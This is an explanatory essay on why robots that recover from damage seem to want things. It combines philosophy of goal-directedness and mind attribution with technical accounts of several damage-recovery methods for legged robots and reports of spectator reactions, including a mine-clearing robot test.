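# Why robots that recover and keep going seem to have a will

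## What it means to say that a robot wants something

A six-legged robot is walking across a laboratory floor when one of its legs breaks off. It lurches and turns on the spot, then sets off again on five legs, limping toward the same mark on the far wall. Engineers have built a number of robots that recover from damage in roughly this way. People who watch them often say that the robot wants to get there or refuses to die. Roboticists, psychologists and philosophers have studied parts of this reaction and of the behaviour that prompts it. This section first separates three claims that an observer may be making.

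The mildest claim is that the robot has a goal, meaning that its actions tend toward the mark on the wall. A stronger claim is that the goal belongs to the robot itself, and not only to the people who built it or sent it across the room. A still stronger claim is that the robot wants to survive, which means that its own continued existence is one of the goals that belong to it.

Each claim includes the one before it, but can be false when the earlier one is true. A homing torpedo steers for a ship, so it has a goal in the mild sense, but the navy chose the ship. A mountaineer who climbs on into a storm pursues a goal of her own at the expense of her chances of survival. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when the battery runs low is more confusing, because its behaviour does tend to keep it running. But its makers added the routine so that the floor would get cleaned, and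 the behaviour by itself supports only the claim that the machine has a goal. The limping robot offers even less evidence of a wish to survive. It was heading for a wall, and walking on a broken body may well wear out its remaining legs, whereas an injured animal would often lie down.

### Persistence and plasticity

Goal-directed behaviour tends toward one outcome and changes when something gets in the way. Philosophers have long identified two properties of it, persistence and plasticity. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) defines persistence as the tendency to return to a course toward the goal after a disturbance. Plasticity is reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different means.

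Lee and McShea quantify both persistence and plasticity, though for plasticity they measure only the effect of the starting point. They score persistence by how much more likely a thing is to move toward the goal than away from it, compared with chance, because a particle drifting at random will sometimes move closer. For plasticity, they compare the length of the path with that of a perfectly directed traveller starting equally far away. They tried the measures on bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and on a person following a heat gradient, and concluded that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that its two components are partly independent.

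A thermostat sits low on such a scale. It will hold a room at 20 degrees against an open window, and Lee and McShea call the temperature of a house with thermostat-driven heating and cooling goal-directed, treating temperature like position in space. But the thermostat measures one quantity and throws one switch, so if the boiler fails it has no other way to warm the room. A homing missile or torpedo does more. In Lee and McShea's example, the noise of a passing pod of whales draws a torpedo off course, and it comes back once the whales have gone. It also finds the ship whether the crew launches it from the south or from the west. But its only method is to steer toward sound. A dog after a piece of meat can follow the smell, go round a fence, dig under it, or sit and beg in front of whoever is holding the meat.

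The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, explains why that variety matters. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs. Someone who looked only at the physiology would probably find nothing common to these movements that sets them apart from the animal's other movements, but they are all ways of getting food. Talk of goals adds nothing to an account of a thermostat, because its wiring diagram already covers everything it does. The limping robot falls somewhere between the torpedo and the dog. It changes its means by changing its gait, but usually within one narrow task.

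Even a ball in a bowl shows persistence and plasticity, because it rolls back to the bottom after every push and from any point on the rim. Lee and McShea recount that the philosopher Ernest Nagel excluded the ball by requiring several internal parts that respond to one another to correct a deviation, as a torpedo's parts do when they turn its rudder. Lee and McShea themselves set no score above which a thing counts as goal-directed.

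Psychologists often use "goal" in a more demanding sense. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, draws on a definition of goals as internal representations of desired states. A torpedo's return to its course does not show that it represents or desires anything. The philosopher Samir Okasha likewise separates the mid-twentieth-century debate about the apparent goal-directedness of living things in general from a debate in animal cognition research over whether non-human animals are capable of goal-directed behaviour at all. A robot might therefore have a goal by Lee and McShea's measures but not in the psychologists' sense.

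### From a test for mind to a kind of machine

Long before anyone could build such robots, the American psychologist William James used the same pattern of behaviour as a test for mind. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he observed that iron filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card for ever and never go round the edge. Romeo makes for Juliet just as directly when nothing stands between them, but if someone builds a wall, he soon climbs it or finds another way. The wall changes only his route, while the card stops the filings from reaching the magnet. James took the pursuit of future ends, together with a choice of means, as the criterion of mentality, and he thought that everybody already used it to tell an intelligent performance from a mechanical one.

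One of James's cases closely resembles that of the robot that loses a leg. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If that foot is then amputated, the frog will often use the left foot instead. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes argued that no mere mechanism would behave this way. A mechanical frog should just wave its stump in the air, much as a trigger that fires the right barrel of a shotgun does not fire the left when the right is empty. James added that the frog does sometimes just wave its stump. He also cited the German philosopher Liebmann, who argued that a clock that runs slow cannot notice this and try to correct it. James took no position on whether these arguments succeed. He used them to show how widely scientists relied on the criterion.

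Liebmann's point about the clock holds for clocks, but engineers were soon building machines that correct their own errors. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) explained purpose with those machines in mind. According to Andrew Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's war work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell could reach it. The paper defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where the goal is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition. A clock does not, even though somebody designed it for a purpose, because its movement has no final condition.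 A gun does not either, because it can be fired at random.

Negative feedback makes the difference. Rosenblueth and colleagues used the term to mean that the error, the gap between an object's position and its goal, controls what the object does next. Suppose the target is 10 degrees to the left of a torpedo's heading. The mechanism turns the rudder left in proportion, the error shrinks to 5 degrees, the rudder eases, and at zero it is straight. If the target moves, a new error appears and the correction begins again. If the correction is too strong, the machine overshoots, corrects the other way, overshoots by more, and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. These patients' hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth. The researchers also ranked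 purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs toward the place where the mouse is going to be.

Feedback explains how an ordinary deterministic mechanism can keep a fixed end while varying its path, without any future state acting on it. It doesn't account for every purpose. Lee and McShea cite the philosopher Israel Scheffler's objection that people have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, neither of which can have sent back a signal to correct the searcher's course. Feedback still undermines James's criterion, because if a torpedo can keep its end fixed and vary its path, doing so does not prove that something has a mind. One can therefore say that a machine has a goal without saying that it longs for anything.

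### What observers go by

The Austrian-born psychologist Fritz Heider put the pattern to a different use in *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), where he tried to set out the concepts ordinary people use to make sense of one another. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, reports that Heider used the term equifinality for reaching a constant end by varying means, and held that it separates intentional action from events that nobody intends. The survey illustrates the point much as James had, with iron filings that a wall stops. Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, add that when nobody intends the outcome, which Heider called impersonal causality, the result varies with the circumstances. They also stress that he was distinguishing the intentional from the unintentional, not people from their surroundings. Grief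 at the thought of a dead brother happens in a person but is still impersonal in Heider's sense, because nobody does it on purpose.

Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the founder of general system theory, had earlier used the word more loosely, for any system that can reach the same equilibrium by many routes. The psychology text *Equifinality* illustrates this with a marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl wherever it is dropped. Equifinality in this sense has nothing to do with intention. Heider's version is stricter. It concerns people's grounds for ascribing an intention, so it can be entirely right about people even when they apply it to a thing that intends nothing. Researchers can also build equifinality into a robot. *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues* describes a robot that always comes to rest in the gap between the same two boxes, for comparison with one that stops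 at arbitrary places.

Anthropomorphism means ascribing human characteristics, especially mental states, to something that is not human. The word leaves open whether the ascription is a mistake. One reason to ascribe mental states to a machine is that doing so can help predict its behavior. *Intentional Systems*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), illustrates this with a chess computer. Someone who knows the program can predict the next move by following its instructions, which Dennett calls the design stance. Someone with unlimited patience could instead trace the electrical currents, which is the physical stance. An opponent at the board can do neither, so they ask what the best move would be for a player who has the computer's information and wants to win. This is the intentional stance, which predicts a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.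 For a system to count as having beliefs and desires in this sense, Dennett requires only that the method predict well. Whether real belief and desire require anything more is disputed.

Dennett observed that people generally reserve the physical stance for breakdowns. When a machine has flood water in it, nobody asks what it is trying to do. A robot that loses a leg and carries on is different, because people can still predict what it will do by asking where it is trying to go. That may be part of why recovery makes such an impression. People also risk carrying over too much from living creatures to robots. Dennett remarked that an observer cannot suppose that creatures shaped by natural selection normally desire their own destruction. But the goals he ascribed to the chess computer were checkmate, winning pieces and defence, and did not include staying switched on.

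### Policy, reward and whose goal it is

Many walking robots now use a policy, a rule that turns sensor readings into actions. The policy is often a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable constants called weights. Many times a second, the network takes in numbers for the robot's joint angles, its tilt and the pressure on its feet, and outputs commands for the motors.

Nobody writes the weights by hand. Engineers find them by training, commonly in a simulation, and for this they write a reward, a formula that scores what the robot does. It might give one point for every metre forward and take away ten for a fall. At first the simulated robot only flails. The training program tries variations, adds up the reward that follows each of them, and shifts the weights so that the actions that led to higher totals become more likely. After a great many rounds the flailing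 has turned into a walk. The engineers can then delete the formula and the robot will walk exactly as before, because only the policy runs on it. So it is misleading to picture the robot as walking in order to get its reward. (Some robots do go back to a score after damage and search for a better gait, but there too the designers decide what the score counts.)

When a robot with a fixed policy loses a leg and stumbles, its sensor readings change, and the new readings produce new commands. If training included enough stumbles, those commands may keep it moving. This is functional adaptation, a change in behaviour that restores performance on a task. The term suits the limping robot because it leaves open whether the robot has a mind.

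To say that the goal is the robot's own is to attribute agency to it, the capacity to act for goals that are in some sense one's own. Theories differ on what agency requires. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, look for the standard of success and failure inside the system, so that a behaviour fails when it disrupts the coordination between the system's own goals and its learned patterns of sensing and moving. A robot that falls over has failed by a standard that an engineer wrote into the reward, but it is not obvious that it has failed by any standard of its own. Theories of learning give little help here because they often take goals as given, as Molinaro and Collins (2023) note in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*.

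Philosophers also ask whether a robot's states have intentionality, which means being about something. A map's intentionality is derived, since the map is about a city only because people made it and read it that way. Many philosophers think a person's thought of the city has original intentionality, which doesn't depend on anyone interpreting it. The number in a robot's memory that stands for its distance from the wall seems more like the map, though some philosophers reject the distinction. Doing something intentionally, in the everyday sense, is a different idea. *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* describes it as requiring a desire for an outcome, a belief that the action will lead there, an intention to act, the skill to do it, and awareness of what one is doing. Someone who watches a robot limp along can see at most the skill.

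### What each kind of evidence can support

The research on persistent robots includes several kinds of work, and they do not all bear on the same claim.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | Claim about the robot it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering demonstrations | Whether performance returns after damage, and by what mechanism | That it has a goal, in the behavioural sense |
| Reports of what spectators said | Which wants people ascribe outside the laboratory | None directly |
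| Experiments with infants, adults and animals | Which movements and situations lead observers to see a goal or a mind | None directly |
| Models of how observers infer goals | Which goal would best make sense of the observed actions | That it has a goal, if the model's assumptions fit the robot |
| Tests of goal-directedness | Whether behaviour depends on the value of its outcome | That it has a goal, in the psychologists' stronger sense |
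| Philosophical argument | What would have to be true of a system for a goal to be its own, or for it to want to survive | That the goal is its own, and that it wants to survive |

Mind attribution, which is what an observer says or implies about another thing's mental states, is the easiest of these to measure in an experiment. If a hundred people all say that a robot wants to live, their answers are good evidence about people but not about the robot, and they may not all mean the same thing. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, asked participants whether robot minds are real and found no common view. Substantial proportions took a realist position, and substantial proportions were agnostic.

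## How robots recover from damage

A robot that has lost a leg can start moving again in several ways. Its program may work out what remains of the body and plan a gait for it, or it may try gaits that it stored beforehand. The robot may instead run a policy trained on so many different bodies that one more unusual body makes little difference. Four machines from the past twenty years illustrate these methods. The two older ones, from 2006 and 2015, are now historical, although researchers still compare new methods with the one from 2015. Each machine's goal is written as a specific formula, so one can check whether anything else in the system represents the robot's own survival.

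### 2006: a robot that works out its own shape

At Cornell University, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. Its control program started without a description of the robot's body. Two sensors measured how far the main body tilted, and eight others checked that the joints had reached the angles set by the program. The program had to find which of the possible flat arrangements of eight limb parts, from a long chain to a branching tree, would produce the measured tilts.

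The robot first made a random movement, which lasted five seconds according to Scientific American's *Resilient Robot Hobbles Along, Even if Injured*. The program then searched for 15 self-models that fitted the readings. Each self-model was a simulated body that specified the lengths of the parts and the order in which they were joined. Many different bodies can account for one movement, so the program next looked for the movement for which the 15 models' predictions differed most. Suppose that lifting the left leg would tilt every simulated body about 5 degrees to the left, while lifting the right leg would tip some 10 degrees to the left and others 10 degrees to the right. Lifting the real robot's left leg would do little to narrow down the models, but lifting its right leg would show which ones are wrong.

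The robot made the chosen movement, and the program used the new readings to discard poor models and vary the better ones. Bongard called this a rough analogue of natural selection. After 16 cycles, the program tested gaits in simulation on the most accurate model until it found one that moved the simulated body forward. The real robot then performed that gait.

To test recovery, the researchers removed the lower part of one leg. The program was built to start modelling again whenever the sensor readings stopped making sense or an outside signal indicated a change. It started from its best existing model and varied only the lengths of the parts, keeping their order, which let it find that one leg had become shorter. It then computed a new gait for the altered body. With this gait the robot hobbled, whereas before the damage it had thrown itself forward rather like an inchworm.

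Choosing movements on which the program's models disagreed helped a good deal. The researchers compared this method with two versions that used random movements, giving each version 30 runs, 16 physical movements per run and about the same amount of computing. The program found the right arrangement of parts in 13 of its 30 runs, which is fewer than half, against 7 and 8 with random movements. After damage left one leg 9.7 centimetres long, its estimate of that length was off by 2.2 centimetres on average, against 5.6 and 4.6 with random movements. For walking, the researchers picked the run whose final models agreed best with one another. Agreement correlated moderately with accuracy, and the program can measure agreement without knowing the robot's true shape.

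Bongard explained in Scientific American why it mattered that the robot needed so few movements. Earlier robots might have needed hundreds of thousands of attempts, and a planetary rover that made so many could damage itself further or fall off a cliff. Bongard was concerned for the robot's safety, but nothing in the program represented that concern. Its three scores measured how well a model fit the tilt readings, how much the models' predictions for a movement differed, and how far a gait carried the simulated body. Only the last measured what the robot was supposed to achieve, and the researchers wrote it into the gait search. If they had scored turning on the spot instead, the program could have used the same self-model to compute a turn.

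The robot represents itself in the sense that its memory holds a model of its own body, but it does not represent its survival. A broken leg appears in the model as a shorter leg, and the only thing that gets worse as a result is the distance the simulated body covers.

### 2015: a map of 13,000 gaits

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, preprint 2014, journal version 2015) describes a robot that responds to a broken leg by searching a store of ready-made gaits for one that still works. The robot does this without working out which leg is broken.

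The robot has six legs and 18 motors, and a depth camera lets it estimate how far it has walked. A set of 36 numbers controls how each leg swings and lifts. Trying out combinations on a damaged robot would take far too long, so the researchers had a computer do most of the search in advance, using a simulation of the intact robot. They sorted gaits by whether each leg spends 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the time on the ground, which gives 15,625 possible types. The computer started with 400 random gaits, then repeatedly copied a stored gait, changed some of its numbers at random, simulated the result, and kept the new gait if it was the fastest of its type so far. After 40 million rounds, which took about two weeks on a 16-core machine, the computer had a map of roughly 13,000 gaits.

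Many gaits are useless to an intact robot. A gait in which the middle left leg barely touches the ground is slower than an ordinary walk, but it becomes valuable if the robot loses that leg.

The search on the real robot starts when its speed drops by an amount that the user has set. The program picks the gait with the highest predicted speed, plus a small bonus for gaits whose speed is uncertain. The robot walks that way for five seconds and measures the distance. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then corrects the predictions. The new prediction for any gait is its speed in simulation plus a weighted sum of the errors found so far, and errors in similar gaits get more weight. With the setting that Cully and colleagues chose, one test noticeably shifts the predictions for about a tenth of the map. The loop ends when

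best speed measured so far ≥ 0.9 × highest speed now predicted for any gait in the map.

The example below shows how this works, using a map of only four gaits with invented speeds in metres per second. Gait B resembles gait A, while C and D do not resemble any other gait.

| | Before any test | After testing A | After testing C | After testing D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait A | 0.30 | 0.05 (measured) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
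| Gait B | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Gait C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 (measured) | 0.19 |
| Gait D | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 (measured) |
| 90% of the highest prediction | 0.270 | 0.225 | 0.198 | 0.171 |
| Best measured speed | none | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Stop? | no | no | no | yes |

Gait A performs badly, so the program also lowers its prediction for the similar gait B without testing it. Gait C reaches a speed of 0.19, but the search continues because D could still reach 0.22, and the program stops only when its best tested gait reaches 90% of that, or 0.198. D also performs badly. The program now predicts that no untested gait will be faster than C, so the robot uses C. The robot is still slower than it was before the damage, but C is now good enough to end the search because each bad result lowers the program's predictions for the damaged body. If the search has not ended after 20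 tests, the program uses the best gait it has found. This happened in 2 of 240 experiments.

Those experiments used a hand-designed tripod gait for comparison, in which the robot always stands on three legs while it moves the other three. The researchers ran each condition 40 times on the physical robot. The table gives medians and pools the tests and times for the four kinds of damage.

| Condition of the robot | Tripod gait (m/s) | Gait after the search (m/s) | Tests | Time |
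|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 | 3 | 24 s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 | 8 (pooled) | 66 s (pooled) |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 | 8 (pooled) | 66 s (pooled) |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 | 8 (pooled) | 66 s (pooled) |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 | 8 (pooled) | 66 s (pooled) |
| Makeshift repair to the tip of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 | 3.5 | 29 s |

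A robot with two legs missing walked at about half the speed the method found for an intact robot, but more than three times as fast as it would have with its old gait. The search took between 24 and 134 seconds in nine out of ten runs with a damaged robot.

The map also limits what the robot can do. In one test, a robotic arm with eight joints had to drop a ball into a bin after being damaged in one of 14 ways. With 12 of these types of damage, the arm succeeded on every run. With the other two, it reached the bin only 60% and 80% of the time, because the postures it needed were not in the map.

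The robot's goal is to maximise a performance function, the distance it covers in a given direction in five seconds. This score guides the whole search after damage, and it does not include survival. When the robot flips over, the camera software returns absurd distances, so the program records any reading below zero or above two metres as zero. A robot on its back therefore scores the same as one that has not moved. Cully and colleagues compare their method with the way injured animals learn which limp hurts least. The searches are similar, but the animal is trying to reduce pain, while the robot's program only measures distance.

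### 2025: one policy for 100,000 bodies

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025), from the robotics company Skild AI, describes a single policy that can control many kinds of legged and wheeled robots without a description of the body it is in. After damage, only the contents of the policy's memory change, while its network weights stay the same. It does not build an explicit self-model or work through a list of gaits.

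The researchers trained the policy in simulation on about 100,000 bodies that a program had generated. The bodies had two or four legs, with or without wheels, and differed in mass, joint order, joint limits and many other properties. None copied the exact measurements of a robot on the market. The same movements don't work for all of these bodies, so to earn a high reward the policy has to infer what sort of body it is controlling from how that body responds to its commands.

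That takes time, and most walking controllers keep only a few hundred milliseconds of recent history. LocoFormer uses a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in a variant that passes information from one stretch of history to the next. With six layers and stretches of 128 time steps, its memory can reach back 896 steps, or about 18 seconds at 50 steps a second. During training, the simulated robot could also make several attempts in the same body without losing its memory, and the rewards from all the attempts were added together. A policy could therefore score well if it fell at first but used what the fall revealed to move better on the next attempt.

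Liu and colleagues tested the policy in simulation on ten existing robots that were not used in its training, with 1,000 randomised environments for each. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how far the robot moved toward a random goal.

| Robot | Type | Score at once | Score after 5 s of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | two legs | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Unitree H1 | two legs | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Fourier GR1 | two legs | 0.95 | 0.99 |
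| LimX TRON1 | two legs, no ankle joints | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Berkeley Humanoid | two legs | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Unitree A1 | four legs | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Boston Dynamics Spot | four legs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ANYmal C | four legs | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| LimX TRON1-W | wheels | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Unitree Go2-W | wheels | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Average | | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Policies trained separately for each robot averaged 0.99. A transformer that received the body's measurements but had a much shorter memory averaged 0.78. An older type of memory network, trained the same way as LocoFormer, scored only 0.37.

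All ten of these robots were intact, so the table shows how well the policy copes with an unfamiliar body, which is only an indirect measure of recovery from damage. The direct evidence comes from physical robots. When the researchers locked a knee of a walking four-legged robot, it tipped forward, shifted its weight back onto three legs, and walked again after 2 to 3 seconds. When they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place with little effect for 7 to 8 seconds, then began to swing its thighs widely and moved off on the stumps. A caption in the same paper gives this recovery time as tens of seconds. When they locked the wheels of a rolling robot, it switched to walking, and it went back to rolling when the wheels turned again. The paper reports recovery times for these individual demonstrations but no success rates, so they are weaker evidence than the 240 experiments with the six-legged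 robot.

The robot's goal comes from an operator's command, which sets the speed and direction, and from the reward used in training, which made the policy follow such commands. The reward gave points for matching the commanded speed and rate of turn. It deducted points for bouncing, rolling, pitching, straying from the normal body height, abrupt joint movements and high motor torque. Liu and colleagues included some of these penalties to prevent damage to the hardware. Moving gently benefits the robot's owners, as does the robot vacuum cleaner's return to its charger.

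The formula also includes an "alive reward" with a constant value of 1. Designers commonly use such a term to give a simulated robot a point for every moment before a fall ends the attempt. This is the closest any of these four machines comes to having a stake in survival, but the name is misleading. The term leaves the finished policy with only a tendency to stay upright, and has nothing to do with battery charge, wear or being switched off.

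The network comes to hold information about the body it controls. Liu and colleagues recorded the average activity in one of its layers during 4,096 runs with four kinds of humanoid robot. The activity looked much the same for all four in the first second, but by five seconds it had separated into a distinct cluster for each kind. The policy thus forms something like the 2006 robot's self-model, though it wasn't designed to, and nobody can read a leg's length directly from it.

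### 2026: modules that imitate experts

Engineers at Northwestern University built robots out of parts that are robots themselves. Each module has two rigid links joined at a central sphere, with its own motor, motion sensor and processor, and can roll along the ground alone. Up to five modules bolt together into a larger body, which the university calls a legged metamachine. In *Agile legged locomotion in reconfigurable modular robots*, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) estimate that five modules allow about 100 billion designs. They used a search program to find some that move well, and built a four-legged one by hand for the amputation experiments.

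In those experiments, a single policy had to control the robot whichever limbs it lost. The researchers first trained separate expert policies for the intact body, for bodies missing one limb or both hind limbs, and for a lone module. They recorded each expert's sensor readings and actions, then trained a transformer on all the recordings to predict the expert's next action. The transformer's input covers the last 60 time steps, or three seconds at 20 commands a second. It includes every module's tilt, rotation, joint position and joint speed, along with past actions. It doesn't include which limbs are missing, so the policy has to respond to the pattern of movement itself.

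The policy always handles five modules, even after an amputation. For the loss of one limb, Yu and colleagues therefore combined recordings of a four-module body with recordings of a lone module rolling. The same policy can control both the severed leg as it rolls away and the body as it limps on.

The researchers trained the policy on robots missing whole modules, then tested it on robots with limbs cut off at random points along their length. For each pattern of limb loss, they sampled ten sets of cuts and simulated each resulting robot five times, for five seconds each time. The policy beat the robot's original walking controller in most cases. It almost always won on patterns of loss absent from its training, such as the loss of two diagonally opposite limbs or any three, and on robots with limbs that were still attached but had no power.

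The study first appeared as a preprint in 2025. Yu and colleagues revised it in February 2026, shortly before the journal PNAS published it under the same title. In the supplement to the revised version, they claim only that the policy usually does better than a controller that never encountered damage, which is a fairly low bar. They don't claim that the robots can recover from any damage.

Press accounts were less precise, and Live Science's *AI compressed billions of years of evolution into seconds*, for example, reported that the modules adapted to keep moving. Each module has enough computing power to control itself, but for convenience the researchers ran the policy on a separate computer that exchanged data with the modules over WiFi. The modules did not communicate with one another directly.

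Some of the liveliest behaviour comes from even simpler methods. When a walking robot lands on its back, the program detects that the robot is the wrong way up and switches to a policy trained only to get the body upright. That policy runs for a fixed time, 1.5 to 5 seconds depending on the design, and then walking resumes. If a lone module cannot start rolling on rough ground, the program gives it a random joint angle. To make a lone module jump, the researchers sent it random angles instead of training a policy.

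The amputation policy is less directly tied to a goal than the other machines are. In training, the experts for the multi-legged bodies got the most reward for moving forward at 0.6 metres a second without turning, and lost reward for jerky actions, overspeeding motors and joints that touched the floor. The lone modules were rewarded for rolling forward. The policy that ran on the damaged robot received none of these rewards. It was trained only to match the experts' actions, so it walks because they walked. Nothing in the system represents the robot's survival. Falling over did end an expert's attempt in simulation, but this mattered because the expert could then earn no more reward for walking.

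### Later work, and robots that monitor their own condition

*FT-WBC* (2026) describes how research on damage recovery has progressed. Early methods handled a few kinds of joint failure, later ones covered a wider range of faults chosen in advance, and recent ones adapt to faults outside their training. Most of this work covers only walking. A robot that also has to reach for something with an arm faces a harder problem, because the posture that keeps it stable on three legs may put the object out of reach.

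Some methods still depend on knowing what is broken. *Swarm-Inspired Generation of Collective Behaviors in Graph Dynamical Systems* (2026) models a robot's legs as a network of linked rhythms. The same trained model controls the robot as it goes from six legs to five and then four, without retraining, but each change of gait comes after the network is updated to list the remaining legs. In *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments*, Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni (2026) trained a program to detect a failed limb from a four-legged robot's internal sensors, so that the controller can select a suitable three-legged gait. They write that the ability to detect and adjust to such damage is the difference between survival and death for humans and animals, and also for robots on remote assignments. But the robot has no stake in its own survival, which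 here means only that a machine far from a repair shop remains useful.

Two studies from October 2026 come closer to giving a robot information about its own condition. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) uses a network to estimate the health of every joint from the last ten steps of commands and responses. Health runs from 1 for a fully working motor to 0 for a dead one. The simulation multiplies each command by this value, so a command for 10 units of force produces 6 in a joint with a health of 0.6. The policy receives the health estimates and can shift work to stronger joints. On flat ground, the simulated two-legged robot Cassie scored 52.1 with this method, compared with 14.9 for an ordinary policy and 16.9 for a policy trained with the same damage but without health estimates. Most of the improvement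 therefore came from the estimates.

Zhang and colleagues' policy is rewarded for the task, and its health estimate is only a means to that reward, though the robot can seem to be looking after itself. In the standard tests, each joint keeps the same health for a whole run, whatever the robot does. Neither resting a weak leg nor overworking it changes its health, so the policy could not have learned to protect its body.

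Some methods rank gaits by short trials, but a gait that does well for a few seconds may get worse when the robot keeps using it. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) addresses this problem. Kim's program runs candidate gaits in simulation for twelve segments of 0.75 seconds and a final three seconds, and learns to predict how well each gait will keep working. After a simulated six-legged robot is damaged, the program uses these predictions to choose short tests, without returning the robot to its starting position between them. Across 108 tasks, this raised the quality of the final gait by about 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a method modelled on that of Cully and colleagues. The share of tasks that ended in very poor walking fell by 28 percentage points. Scores remained low after amputations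 and fractures, so the robot often walked badly even with a better choice of gait.

Kim's program predicts a quantity called survival for each gait and uses it when choosing what to try. No other system described here uses a quantity with that name during recovery. Survival is the share of the twelve segments in which the robot mostly keeps its body off the ground, at a reasonable height and tilted by less than 45 degrees, so a gait that does this in nine segments scores 0.75. The score doesn't measure damage or battery charge, and an undamaged robot lying on the floor with a full battery would score zero.

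### What a demonstration can settle

The most informative of these experiments remove one part of the system and test how performance suffers. When Cully and colleagues removed the map and ran the same kind of search over all 36 numbers, it found no working gait. Similar comparisons showed that the health estimates for Cassie and the chosen movements of the 2006 robot helped. Such results show that the adaptation works and which part of the mechanism is responsible.

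A film of one recovery shows that the recovery is possible, but not how often it happens or how many attempts came before it. Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) acknowledges that robot videos, shot under clean and controlled conditions, create "an illusion of competence". It also provides a useful comparison for the company's own film of the robot with cut legs. With a controller trained for just one robot, the robot flipped over after the same damage.

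A film of a robot recovering from damage does not show how it recovered. A robot that stands still, makes a few odd movements and then limps away may be correcting a model of its body, trying stored gaits one by one, or running a policy that needed only a few seconds of new sensor readings to adapt. In all three cases the robot has a goal in the mild sense, and people chose what counts as success.

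These experiments cannot explain why people react to the robots as they do, because the engineers measured only the robots. Someone who watches the robot with the cut legs sees an animal-like body with parts missing, several seconds of failed steps and then a sudden success, perhaps with an interpretation already in the headline. Any of these might make the viewer think that the robot wants to go on. To separate their effects, researchers would have to show people versions of the film that differ in only one respect.

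## What people said when they watched persistent machines

Most records of what people say about persistent machines come from news stories, reviews and online comments. Nobody controlled what these spectators saw, and often a journalist or a press officer chose the words. The reports are most useful when someone has also described how the machine worked, because readers can then check a phrase such as "refuses to die" against the mechanism.

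### The robot that stepped on mines

*Bots on the Ground*, Joel Garreau's May 2007 article in the Washington Post, opens with a live-fire test at the Yuma Test Grounds in Arizona. Mark Tilden, a robotics physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had built a five-foot-long mine-clearing robot modelled on a stick insect. Each time it found a mine, it lost a leg in the explosion, picked itself up and went on with the legs it had left. Eventually it was dragging itself forward on one leg. Tilden was ecstatic, but the army colonel in command stopped the test. He could not stand watching the burned and crippled machine, and said the test was inhumane.

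The robot was doing what Tilden had designed it to do. Tilden (1995), in *Biomorphic Robots as a Persistent Means for Removing Explosive Mines*, assumed that the only sure way to find and remove a mine is to step on it. A walking robot puts more than twice its weight on each leg in turn, so a 40-pound machine presses down with over 80 pounds, enough to set off a standard mine. Thin steel legs would give the blast little to push against. Tilden expected each explosion either to flex the leg, flip the robot over so that it walked on its knees, remove a bit of leg without stopping it, or shatter it. Because some robots might be shattered, he wanted them to cost less than the mines they removed, about $27 each.

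An analogue circuit with as few as 12 transistors controlled such a walker, without a computer or a program. Signals feeding back through the circuit produced the stepping. Tilden nevertheless called his machines' design "survivalist" and wrote that they were alive in the way that ants are, because they fight for their survival "at a local level". But he added that they were not intelligent enough to understand that they were in a minefield, or to wish they were somewhere else. Some of his robots moved toward bright light to power their solar cells, which tended to keep them running, as the vacuum cleaner's return to its charger does. A minesweeper, however, could not do its job if it avoided mines.

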